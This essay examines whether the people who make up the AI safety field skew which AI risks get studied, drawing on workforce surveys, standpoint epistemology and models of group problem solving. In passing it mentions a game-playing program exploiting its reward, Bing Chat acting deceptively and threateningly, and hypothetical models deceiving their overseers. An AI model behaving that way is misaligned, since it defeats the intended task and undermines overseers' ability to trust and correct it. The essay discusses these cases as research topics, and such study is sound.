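# Does who works on AI safety bias which AI risks get studied?

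## What the claim says and who works on AI safety

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their work includes testing new AI models for dangerous abilities, looking for ways to keep them under human control, and advising governments on rules for them. Critics say the people in the field are too alike in gender, nationality, training and outlook, and therefore study some dangers and overlook others. Defenders reply that the central technical problems are the same whoever works on them, or that only an unusual group would have taken the danger from advanced AI seriously in the first place.

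Two researchers with equal skill in machine learning might study different risks because of their backgrounds. Suppose one spent her student years in a reading group on human extinction and made most of her friends there, while the other grew up under a government that searched phone records to find its opponents. Given the same grant, the first might study whether an AI model can deceive the people who test it, and the second might study how a government could use that model to watch an entire population. Both choices are reasonable. But if almost everybody in the field came to it through reading groups on extinction, nobody may study surveillance, even though no individual researcher made a mistake.

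### Three versions of the claim

Critics who say the field's makeup biases its work may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

People who make this claim usually mean that who works on AI safety affects which risks get studied at all. The standard example contrasts misalignment with concentration of power. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. In 2016, for instance, researchers at OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Concentration of power is a small group of people using AI to gain lasting, unchecked control over everyone else. For example, a president might replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse an unlawful order, with AI systems that never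 refuse. Those systems would do exactly what their user intended, so a researcher who looked only for unintended goals would miss the danger.

Critics may instead mean that who works on AI safety affects how risks are framed. Two people can agree that a risk matters and disagree about what sort of problem it is. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 researchers in alignment, the part of the field that works on misalignment. The women were slightly less inclined than the men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, or to think that the work requires a background in computing, mathematics or engineering. Someone who thinks in terms of control will probably look for better ways to monitor models, while someone who thinks in terms of coexistence may look to law or the design of institutions.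 But the sample had almost nine men for every woman, so the comparison rests on roughly a dozen women.

The remaining version of the claim concerns the alignment target, which is the set of values, preferences or instructions that developers train an AI system to follow. Developers often set it with preference data: people compare two answers from a model and mark the better one, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of answer they favoured. This method is useful because people find it easier to judge an answer to a complex request than to write one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini note in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). If a user asks whether to turn down a job abroad to look after an ageing father, annotators who prize independence and annotators who prize family duty will mark different answers as better, and the model will lean towards the views of whichever group did the marking.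 The makeup of the annotators therefore matters too, though they may never have heard of the AI safety field. Even if researchers divided their attention perfectly among the risks, they could still build one culture's values into the models.

### From composition to agenda

The word "composition" covers gender, ethnicity, country, class, discipline and shared worldview, and a field can be narrow in one of these and broad in another. For any of them to bias the agenda, four things have to be true:

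1. The field's composition differs from that of some comparison group.
2. The difference brings with it different beliefs, experience or methods.
3. Those beliefs, experiences or methods change which problems people choose.
4. The resulting agenda departs from what the evidence about the problems warrants.

A ratio of nine men to one woman is very far from that of the world's population, but closer to that of software engineering or physics, where the organisers of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, estimate that around 80% of people are men. The right comparison depends on the criticism. A critic who thinks the AI safety field lacks knowledge of how AI harms people will want to compare it with the people AI affects. If the complaint is about unfair hiring, the pool of qualified applicants is a better comparison.

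MATS also has some evidence on whether different people choose different problems. Across two application rounds in 2024 and early 2025, 719 applicants gave their gender. Men expressed more interest than women in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a model, while women expressed more interest in AI governance. These were the largest gaps in each direction. The organisers suspected that earlier training explained much of the difference, since men predominate in software and physics and women in the humanities. If they are right, the gap mostly reflects discipline rather than gender, and recruiting more women from physics departments would do little to change the research agenda. Applicants' stated interests may also differ from what they go on to research.

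The research agenda can also influence who joins the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that presenting AI safety as an effort to reduce existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) may put off researchers who care about safety but approach it differently. Seeing a narrow group work on a narrow set of topics at one point in time is therefore not enough to tell whether the group shaped the topics, the topics shaped the group, or a third factor, such as funding, shaped both.

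The last condition on the list, that the agenda departs from what the evidence warrants, is the hardest to establish. It separates agenda bias from specialisation. Agenda bias is a gap between the attention a problem gets and the attention it merits, caused by who is choosing rather than by evidence about the problem. Nobody objects when a cardiology ward treats no broken legs, but people would have grounds for complaint if the town had no other ward for fractures, or if the cardiologists controlled the whole hospital's budget. Similarly, a separate research community, AI ethics, studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. If that community has the staff and influence it needs, safety researchers can leave discrimination alone without anyone being worse off.

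Safety researchers also have a substantive reason to focus on extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in a 2023 interview that once humanity is extinct, all the other issues cease to matter. Whether his argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, quotes the remark and objects that whoever sets the threshold for catastrophe decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". On this view, anti-Black racism, with its history of slavery and colonialism, is a catastrophe already under way.

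Silva's complaint about influence is harder to answer by appealing to specialisation. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that define when a model becomes too dangerous to release without further safeguards. These frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and most, though not NVIDIA's or Cohere's, contain no trigger for racial discrimination. Once one community's priorities become the rules for a whole industry, its members can no longer say that they are only working on their own specialty. But the gap in the frameworks is not enough to show that anyone's demographic background caused it. Companies may find it easier to write a threshold for an ability they can test before release than for a harm that emerges in housing offices and courts.

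### What counts as AI safety

If 100 research projects include 60 on misalignment and 40 on discrimination by AI systems, an observer who counts them all as AI safety will report that the field gives 40% of its effort to discrimination. An observer who classifies the discrimination projects as AI ethics will report zero, although the research is the same. Any measurement of the field's skew therefore depends on what counts as AI safety, and researchers disagree about that.

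The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe three possible definitions of AI safety. Under the Safety Conception, a project counts as AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on discrimination, breaches of privacy, misinformation and the private concentration of power. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field wholly or mainly to large-scale disasters from future systems, which makes most of those topics marginal. The Engineering Conception includes any work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. It could therefore include work on discrimination that used those methods, but not philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would seek power.

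Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many safety researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but often act as though one of the narrower definitions were true. The two philosophers want practice to follow the broad definition, partly for a technical reason. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of the text its developers trained it on, so a boundary between social and catastrophic harm separates problems that have the same cause. They also argue that a community organised by the broad definition would prevent more harm, because it would rank every project by its expected contribution and rule none out in advance. Work on catastrophe would still rank first if it had the most merit.

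The technical point is persuasive. But the argument about preventing harm describes a community that already ranks projects by their true merit, which assumes much of what critics of the field dispute. Real researchers have to estimate merit, and critics worry that researchers' backgrounds distort those estimates. A broad definition of AI safety would make discrimination a candidate for study without ensuring that anyone weighed it fairly. It would also leave out some concerns about power. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place many questions about who may legitimately hold power outside AI safety, because these questions are not naturally about reducing harm.

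Researchers who count AI safety publications must first decide what counts as safety. Silva instructed a language model to place each paper in exactly one class, with discrimination under ethics and misalignment under safety. Silva acknowledges that these definitions are the study's main design decision. A scarcity of work on discrimination among the "safety" papers therefore partly results from the sorting rule. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh instead began with a broad search for papers about AI that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and they found a field in which extinction is one concern among many.

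### Who works in the field

Headcounts have the same uncertainty. A September 2025 tally, compiled from organisations' websites, counted about 600 full-time-equivalent posts in technical AI safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The tally is probably an undercount because it leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label. It also includes organisations with much wider interests. For example, it lists 25 posts at one Cambridge research centre, where a member thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the risks of transformative AI.

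The field is changing so quickly that any description of it soon becomes outdated. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that itself recruits for the field, puts the number of full-time workers at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It also cites an estimate by two training organisations that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 non-research fellows will go through AI safety programmes in 2026. That is roughly twice the full-time workforce of 2025, though many fellows will not stay in the field.

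The best available figure for gender comes from Berg and colleagues, who found a ratio of almost nine men to one woman in 2024. They recruited nearly all their respondents through posts on two online forums popular with the field's established community, so the sample largely misses people who do not read those forums. The ratio seemed closer to five to one among respondents with less than six months' experience. Most of the alignment researchers in the sample were under 30.

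The evidence on which disciplines people in AI safety come from is mostly indirect. Technical posts outnumber the rest, and the fellowship figures for 2026 lean much further towards research. Berg and colleagues surveyed alignment researchers, and more than 55% agreed that their field should draw on more disciplines. Some named psychology, neuroscience, law and philosophy.

Most organisations in the 2025 tally are American or British. Peking University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association together account for 25 of its roughly 1,130 posts. The compiler found organisations with a web search and an AI research tool, and a reader soon advised him to look through Chinese research institutes. Some of the apparent Western dominance may therefore be due to how he searched.

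Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good, supplied much of the field's early staff and money. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, describes a survey of career influences in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four strongest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, which grew out of the movement, and 12% named an effective altruism conference. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants and chose respondents whose work it considered valuable, so people who entered the field by other routes are probably under-represented.

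The nearest figures for ethnicity and class come from the effective altruism movement, not the AI safety field. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 75% of respondents identified as White, and almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. However, not all effective altruists put AI first. AE Studio, the company where Berg and colleagues work, surveyed about 250 of them in 2024. Respondents rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, but the survey deliberately excluded anyone doing technical alignment work.

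## Philosophical arguments from social position

Some philosophers defend standpoint epistemology, the view that social position affects what people can know and that some disadvantaged positions can give an advantage in knowledge. They think a group's place in society makes its blind spots partly predictable. If this is right, a critic who knows who works on AI safety has grounds to suspect bias before anyone counts the field's papers.

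*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) traces the idea to Hegel, who thought the relation between master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side. Marx and his followers argued the same about workers and employers. An employer may see wages as a fair price for labour, while a worker who can't afford to quit has reason to doubt that the bargain is free. *The Feminist Standpoint* (Hartsock, 1983) extended the argument from class to gender. Women contributed to the household's subsistence and raised its children, so their lives differed systematically from men's. Hartsock thought this difference was enough to begin building a feminist standpoint, though not to complete it.

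### Situation, advantage and achievement

The least controversial part of standpoint theory is that all knowledge is socially situated. *Why Standpoint Matters* (Wylie, 2003) explains that people's place in a hierarchy shapes what they know through their material conditions, their work, the people they deal with and the concepts they have for describing these things. Harding gives the sociologist Dorothy Smith's example that the better women did the housework, the less men noticed it was work.

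Opinions can depend on social position without all being equally good, because a view from a particular position can still be accurate. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) calls the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick", and she accuses relativists of a similar trick because they claim to see equally well from everywhere.

A bolder thesis is that some disadvantaged positions give people an advantage in understanding certain things. Wylie's main example is Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*, whose heroine is a black domestic worker working temporarily for a rich white family. The family assume she is stupid and talk freely in front of her. She learns more from other domestic workers, has had to learn to read employers' motives quickly, and has no stake in the family's good opinion of itself, so she understands the murder better than the officials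 who investigate it.

Wylie limits the thesis to particular topics. Workers in a factory on the Mexican border may know exactly how managers get the most out of them, but have no way to find out why the company moved the factory there from West Virginia. Oppression often includes being denied the education and information needed to explain such a move.

Most standpoint theorists also hold that people achieve a standpoint by working together, and don't acquire one simply by being disadvantaged. Wylie (2012), in *Standpoint Matters*, recalls how activists in the 1960s and 1970s struggled to describe what people now call sexual harassment. A secretary whose boss kept touching her knew that something was wrong, but to see her experience as part of a pattern, she needed to hear from other women and have a name for it. The philosopher Kai Milanovich (2025) adds that a critical standpoint should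 not simply adopt the beliefs of marginalised people, because the dominant ideology distorts those beliefs too. He notes that another philosopher, Bright, disputes that a standpoint has to be achieved.

Archaeology suggests that people can sometimes change a field's agenda without first working together to develop a standpoint. Wylie describes how a group of mostly women brought neglected questions about gender into the discipline. They belonged to the first cohorts of archaeologists in which more than 20% were women. Yet nearly half of the attendees at the first conference on the archaeology of gender, in 1989, disavowed any affiliation with feminism. If AI safety resembles archaeology, hiring different people might be enough to change what it studies. But if a standpoint always takes collective work, new recruits would also need time together, and contact with the communities they came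 from, before they noticed much that their colleagues had missed.

### How a whole field can miss something

Harding's contribution matters most for agenda bias, because she explains why good scientific practice may fail to correct it. When several teams repeat an experiment, a result that depends on one team's values tends to stand out because the other teams fail to reproduce it, but values that every team shares produce no disagreement. If ten laboratories test whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, and one designs its test badly, the other nine will probably expose the mistake. But replication won't reveal that none of the ten asked whether the police could use the model to identify protesters.

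The usual rules of scientific method apply once someone has a hypothesis to test, and leave the choice of problem largely to the researcher. Harding wants the rules to cover that choice too. Under what she calls "strong objectivity", scientists would examine their own community's assumptions as critically as their data, and would start their research from the lives of people the community has pushed to the margins. She says these lives supply the problems and research agendas, "not the solutions".

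She also denies that only marginalised people can do this, since Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. By the same reasoning, a field made up entirely of prosperous Californians could start from the life of a dissident whose government has just bought a powerful AI model. Harding does think this takes effort, because members of dominant groups have to listen to other people, learn those people's histories and look for their own part in the harm. She also wants women to help direct the agendas of political movements that claim to include them. To conclude from her theory that a narrow field must have a narrow agenda, one also has to assume that people in narrow fields rarely make the effort to learn from others.

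### An argument about AI risk

Applied to AI safety, the reasoning can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. People exposed to a harm tend to notice it, and to understand how it works, sooner than other people do.
2. Researchers choose their problems partly from what they and their colleagues have noticed.
3. What exposed people notice rarely reaches a field that has none of them in it.
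4. The AI safety field has few members who are exposed to a particular harm.
5. Therefore, the field will probably give that harm less attention than it merits.

The conclusion also assumes that nothing offsets the effect of the missing members. A rich funder with a special interest in the harm could more than offset it.

The argument works fairly well when the harm is a state's misuse of AI against its own citizens. Someone who has had to hand over her phone at a checkpoint knows which messages the police look for and how her neighbours changed their behaviour afterwards, which an engineer abroad might never think to ask about. But exposure helps less when the state hides what it is doing, because the people affected, like the factory workers in Wylie's example, then know the effects far better than the cause. For instance, a man whom a secret scoring system has marked as disloyal may notice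 only that he keeps failing to get a job.

It is also plausible that researchers draw on what they have noticed, since they have no formal procedure for deciding where to look. The premise that news of the harm rarely reaches outsiders is weaker. Exiles, journalists and human rights groups write about surveillance at length, and any AI safety researcher can read their work. A critic would have to show that researchers don't read it or don't act on it.

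It is also unclear how few people in the field have such experience. The 2025 tally found most AI safety organisations in the United States and Britain, but it counted posts and did not record where the people in them grew up. A researcher in London, for example, may have grown up under a government that jailed its critics.

An AI system that deceives its overseers is a harder case for the argument, because no community has lived with such systems for long or on a large scale. The people with the most relevant exposure are those who build, test and use AI models. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant, and users found that it could be deceptive, aggressive and even threatening. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Users noticed the problem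 because they were using the product, and their class or nationality had little obvious bearing on whether they noticed it. Researchers needed access to the company's records to understand the cause. The premise that exposed people notice problems sooner is therefore still true here, but the people with the advantage are heavy users and laboratory staff, many of whom the field already employs.

Choosing problems only from lived experience could even be dangerous, because the field would favour harms that have already happened. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. If an AI system deceived its overseers well enough, there might be no victims to consult until it was too late to act on what they said.

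Harding's point about shared assumptions still applies to deception, though. If every researcher pictured a deceptive model as one that makes false statements, they might never test whether a model can mislead people by leaving things out. A fraud investigator might think of that, and so might a warehouse worker who knows which of his supervisor's checks he can pass without doing the job properly. Their experience could suggest hypotheses, but experiments would have to show whether AI models behave similarly. But the investigator's insight comes from her occupation rather than from social disadvantage, so recruiting by discipline might help more here than recruiting by gender or country.

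### Objections

Critics have accused standpoint theorists of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some nature that gives them the same insight. Women in Lagos may have little in common with women in Oslo, and women within each city disagree with one another. Wylie replies that standpoint theorists of every kind now reject this assumption, and doubts that any ever held it. Harding likewise says there is no typical woman's life from which to start inquiry, and recommends starting from many lives that conflict with one another.

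This reply saves the theory but makes it harder to use. A laboratory that wants to know whether it has missed something about surveillance has to work out whose experience is relevant, rather than simply hire "a woman" or "someone from the Global South". In *Strong objectivity*, Harding (1995) acknowledges that standpoint approaches have real limitations but thinks most critics have focused on misreadings.

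Critics also charge standpoint theory with circularity. To show that domestic workers understand a household better than their employers do, someone has to know what the household is like. But if all knowledge is situated, that person's account also comes from a social position, and a sceptic can ask why anyone should trust it. Wylie discusses a related complaint from Susan Hekman, who wrote that standpoint theorists promise a more objective account of society but offer no argument that their method would deliver one.

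Wylie answers that people can judge the results by familiar tests: whether an account fits the evidence, whether it is consistent with itself and with what is already well established, and whether it explains much. An employer and a domestic worker can both apply these tests, so neither has to accept the other's authority in advance. A social position therefore gives people an advantage on a particular subject only if it leads them to better accounts of it, and Wylie says that which standpoints matter "cannot be settled in the abstract".

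Her answer avoids the circularity, but it makes the advantage an empirical hypothesis, and critics such as the philosopher Cassandra Pinnick have complained that it has little empirical support. Wylie's most detailed example is a domestic worker in a novel, whose author could choose to make the character right. The archaeologists are a real case, but a few successes don't show how often outsiders raise questions that lead nowhere. Historians would need to count failures as well as successes to test Harding's claim that values which advance democracy have systematically produced less distorted beliefs than other values have.

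The philosophical argument is a reason to look for gaps in AI safety research, and to look first at harms whose likely victims are missing from the field. It doesn't show how large any gap is. Two people could accept every premise and still disagree about whether surveillance should get one more project in every hundred or thirty more.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues that people who are invited in are rarely representative of those who aren't, so inviting new people may not fill the gaps. A fellowship in Cambridge that sought applicants from poor countries would probably attract people who speak good English, have a degree from a leading university, and can afford to spend months on an application that might fail. They might know little more than their British colleagues about how the police treat street traders.

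Standpoint theorists have some replies to him. Haraway had already warned against romanticising the views of the powerless or claiming to speak from their position. She argued that seeing from below takes skill, and that situated knowledge belongs to communities rather than isolated individuals. On that view, a laboratory might learn more about surveillance from a lasting partnership with an organisation of surveilled people than from one new colleague who is expected to speak for them. But someone still has to choose the organisation, and its leaders may be unrepresentative too.

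### From feminist philosophy to existential risk

Researchers who study existential risk have made related arguments about their own community. The *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* came out of a May 2023 workshop held by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Eighteen people signed it, and its principal author was Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford. The signatories wrote that global inequality keeps many important voices out of the field, and that a few people and funders should not decide which approaches receive support. They also cited *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, when claiming that views about existential risk are tied to views about what would be good or bad. If so, a field whose members share one set of values might agree on its priorities without having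 better evidence for them.

Most of the signatories' reasons differ from those of standpoint theorists. They argued that the community should spread its effort across several methods because evidence about existential risk is so sparse. They also expected disagreement to produce ideas that nobody would have reached alone, and broad coalitions to be politically useful. All of this could be true even if disadvantaged people had no special insight. The signatories accepted that pluralism would take time and money and make the field slower to agree on priorities.

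When the statement appeared on a forum for effective altruists, several commenters called it vague. One argued that if differences are always a strength, the field should recruit more homophobes and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. The signatories presumably wanted neither, he said, so they should have given readers a criterion for which differences to seek. He suspected that they really wanted to make effective altruism more like other left-wing movements and to hire people on grounds other than merit.

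In the replies, which seem to be mostly Futerman's, he firmly denied wanting to turn effective altruism into another left-wing movement. On hiring, he wasn't sure that the statement called for setting merit aside, and said that some signatories might favour doing so and others might not. He thought that the community could work out its limits as it grew. As examples of neglected approaches, he suggested that researchers could borrow the concepts of vulnerability and exposure from the study of natural disasters, or develop a conservative political philosophy of existential risk from Edmund Burke's ideas. He guessed that the community would have considered a pause in AI development much earlier if it had discussed AI alongside geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate).

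These examples are more useful than general praise of difference because other researchers can try them out. But the demand for a criterion was fair, and standpoint theory meets it better than the statement did. On Wylie's account, a difference matters when it gives people evidence or questions that bear on the problem. This criterion includes having lived under a government that spies on its citizens, if the problem is surveillance, and excludes disliking gay people.

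The thread also shows how selection might work against pluralism. A commenter who hoped to build a community in Nigeria around longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, complained that lack of support kept people in the Global South out of the conversation. The complaint about money may well be justified. But people who already share the field's moral outlook are more likely to read its forums and apply for its grants, so better funding could make the field more international without changing its priorities much.

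Futerman seems to have doubted that pluralism would help all areas of research equally. In one reply, he was unsure how much purely technical alignment research would gain from being fully part of the broader field rather than staying in conversation with it, and he expected many signatories to disagree.

Casper and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI researchers in general, most of whom do not work on safety. They describe a community dominated by White and Asian, English-speaking men, who are much wealthier than most people and tend to benefit from new technology. They give fairness research as one example. Western discussions often centre on race and gender, whereas in India caste, religion and 22 official languages matter too, so a system that passes a Western fairness test could still discriminate by caste.

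They also suspect that people who benefit from AI will produce more evidence of its benefits than of its harms. If so, the makeup of AI research would lead people to neglect misalignment as well as surveillance, and the AI safety field would partly correct that bias. But Casper and colleagues offer another explanation for the same pattern, which is that researchers whose employers sell AI have a reason to play down its dangers, wherever they grew up. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference.

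## Models and experiments on diverse groups

A mixed group might do better than a uniform one even if disadvantaged people have no special insight. Cognitive diversity may be enough, meaning that members represent problems, search for solutions or make predictions differently, so they don't all make the same mistakes. Economists and philosophers have modeled this idea mathematically, and psychologists have studied real teams. A critic who applies their results to the AI safety field's agenda must also assume that people who differ in gender, country or training think differently, and that thinking differently helps a field choose its problems as well as solve them.

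### Averaging forecasts

The economist Scott Page, in *Making the Difference*, argues that people with diverse tools can outperform people of higher ability, both at solving problems and at making predictions. The simplest result of this kind is an identity, an equation that is true whatever numbers one puts into it:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the predictions

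The group's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and the variance measures how widely those predictions spread around that average. The identity follows from splitting each person's error into two parts, the difference between their prediction and the group's average and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them over the group gives the variance plus the group's squared error. The cross term disappears because the differences from the group's average sum to zero.

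Suppose three researchers forecast how many serious incidents AI agents will cause next year. They forecast 2, 4 and 6, and the true number is 10. Their average forecast is 4, so the group's squared error is 36, which equals the average individual squared error (38.67) minus the variance of the forecasts (2.67). If a researcher who forecasts 18 replaces the one who forecast 6, the group's average rises to 8 and its squared error falls to 4 (54.67 minus 50.67), even though the newcomer's forecast is off by 8, as much as the worst of the original three.

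The newcomer helps because she errs in the opposite direction from her colleagues. If she had forecast 60, the variance would have been much larger, about 723, but the average individual error would have risen to about 867 and the group's error to 144. Disagreement therefore isn't enough to make a group more accurate. The example still gives good reason to worry about a field whose members read the same forums, because if they all underestimate a danger for the same reason, averaging their forecasts won't remove the error.

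The identity also applies only to questions with a true answer, such as how many incidents will happen next year. Better forecasts would help researchers decide whether to spend a grant on deceptive models or on police surveillance, but no fact about next year will settle which they should have chosen.

### Searching for the best solution

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, used a computer simulation to study groups that search for a solution together. It works as follows:

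1. The computer arranges 2,000 points in a ring and gives each one a random value between 0 and 100. Each point represents a possible solution, such as an engine design, and its value represents how good the solution is.
2. Each simulated problem solver has a search rule made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one step clockwise and moves there if the value is higher. It then looks four steps ahead of wherever it is standing, then eleven, and then starts again with one. It stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value.
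3. There are 1,320 such rules. The computer scores each of them by the average value at which it stops, counting every point on the ring as a starting point.
4. The computer puts the ten highest scorers in one group and ten randomly chosen solvers in another. The members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until nobody can find an improvement.

In one typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 individually, and the ten random solvers averaged 85.6. But in groups, the random solvers reached 94.7 and the best solvers 93.2. Over 50 runs, the random groups averaged 94.53 and the best groups 92.56. Letting the solvers look up to 20 steps ahead instead of 12 widened the gap, to 96.08 for the random groups and 93.52 for the best. Doubling the group size while keeping 12 steps narrowed it, to 94.72 for the random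 groups and 93.78 for the best.

The random group does better because the best solvers are too similar. On any given ring, a few step lengths happen to work well, so the top scorers tend to share them and get stuck in the same places. A group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck. A random group tries more step lengths, so usually at least one member can move on.

The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson takes Hong and Page to have shown that it isn't a conceptual truth that the best individuals make the best team. Choosing the fastest runners works for a relay team because each one makes the team faster, whoever else is on it, but even a good search rule adds little to a team that already has nine like it.

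### The dispute over the theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. They assumed that solvers never move to a worse solution and that no solver always finds the best one. They also assumed that whenever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it, and that one solver is better than all the rest. They argued that under these assumptions there are always some group sizes at which randomly drawn solvers beat the best solvers from a larger random draw.

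The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She illustrated the proof with six solvers, one for each face of a die, with number 1 the best. If you roll the die 50 times, you will almost certainly get at least one copy of each solver, and together the six always find the best solution. If you instead roll it 10,000 times and keep the 50 best solvers that come up, you will almost certainly have 50 copies of number 1, which get stuck wherever a single copy would. The first group wins, but it contains every solver, including the best one. An employer can't hire 50 copies of one applicant, so Thompson concluded that the theorem had no bearing on hiring.

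She also found a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. A solver could satisfy their assumptions by moving between two solutions of equal value, without improving on either. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, for example, that no two solutions are equally good.

The economist Daniel Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, and said she didn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. The missing condition is easy to add, and Page had added one in a 2007 book. But a valid theorem may still be uninformative about people, and the copies are a serious problem for applying this one to them. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) removes the copies and the random selection, and derives a theorem in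 which ability beats diversity.

Thompson's criticism of the simulation led to a more useful exchange. She suspected that the random group won because of its randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve a search. The groups she assembled to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Kuehn agreed that her point about randomness was valuable.

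However, Hong and Page's measure compares two rules position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both check the same three distances. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) instead chose groups whose members covered as many different distances as possible. These groups did significantly better than the random ones. Diversity therefore does seem to explain the result, if diversity means having more approaches to try. A laboratory whose new recruits look different from its current staff but use the same methods would gain nothing in this model.

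### When expertise wins

Grim and colleagues repeated the original simulation 1,000 times with groups of nine, and the random group won 97.6% of the time. But they doubted that the best solvers, who made up the losing group, were really experts. Hong and Page assigned every value on the ring independently, so a rule's success on one ring doesn't predict its success on the next, and the best solvers were merely lucky. A real expert on fuel efficiency, by contrast, should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

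To model expertise, Grim and colleagues made the ring smoother. They set random values at only some of the points and joined those values with straight lines, so that good solutions tended to lie near other good ones. Once the average gap between the random points exceeded about four steps, the group of best solvers began to outscore the random group. At around the same smoothness, a solver's score on one ring began to predict its score on another, as expected of an expert. The best solvers' lead was reliable but small. At an average gap of six steps, they scored the equivalent of 76.0 out of 100, and the random group 75.6.

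The random group did better again after other changes. On a ring with an average gap of eight steps, it moved back ahead when the rules could use numbers up to 24. It also did better when all the members searched at once and then restarted from the best point anyone had found. Random solvers did better in larger groups, and the best solvers did better in smaller ones. In many respects, mixtures of the two did better than either kind alone.

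Hong and Page's results are too sensitive to the details of the model to support a general policy, although universities and government bodies have cited them in support of their diversity policies. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that the models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability, although it sometimes may. Applying them to AI safety would first require knowing what its problems are like. If a researcher who is good at finding hidden behaviour in one AI model is usually good at finding it in the next, the smoother ring is a better comparison, and a laboratory with a small team might do best to hire the top candidates. If each new AI model requires new methods, past success is a poorer guide to whom the laboratory should hire.

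A more basic problem with using the simulation as evidence of agenda bias is that every solver sees the same values on the ring, so they all agree about which solutions are better. People who disagree about whether AI safety should focus on misalignment or on concentration of power disagree about those values. The simulation also includes no way for a solver to tell the group that it is searching the wrong ring.

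### Dividing a community's labour

Philosophers of science have built models that are closer to the choice of an agenda, because they cover how many researchers should pursue each line of work. Philip Kitcher began this literature in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. One method has a 60% chance of success if all ten use it and a 50% chance if five do. A second method has a 30% chance with five people. Each chemist might sensibly prefer the first method, but the chance that at least one method works is 60% if they all choose the first and 65% if they split evenly, assuming the methods succeed or fail independently.

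Kitcher noticed that ambition can produce this division. With ten people on the first method, each has only a 6% chance of making the discovery. If a chemist would have a 15% chance of success working alone on the second method, she has a selfish reason to switch, even allowing for the risk that the others finish first. Kitcher's model assumes that the scientists know which problem they are working on, which methods are available, and how likely each method is to succeed with a given number of people.

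In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon modelled scientists who don't know in advance which approaches to a topic are worth trying. They placed these simulated scientists on a landscape where each location represents an approach and its height represents the significance of the resulting work. The scientists could see only the locations around them. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided them, and the mavericks found the peaks more effectively. J. McKenzie Alexander and colleagues (2015) later identified errors behind these conclusions and argued that seeking novelty need not be the best strategy. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, however, the modellers have already chosen the topic, and a scientist who tries an approach learns its true significance, whatever her background.

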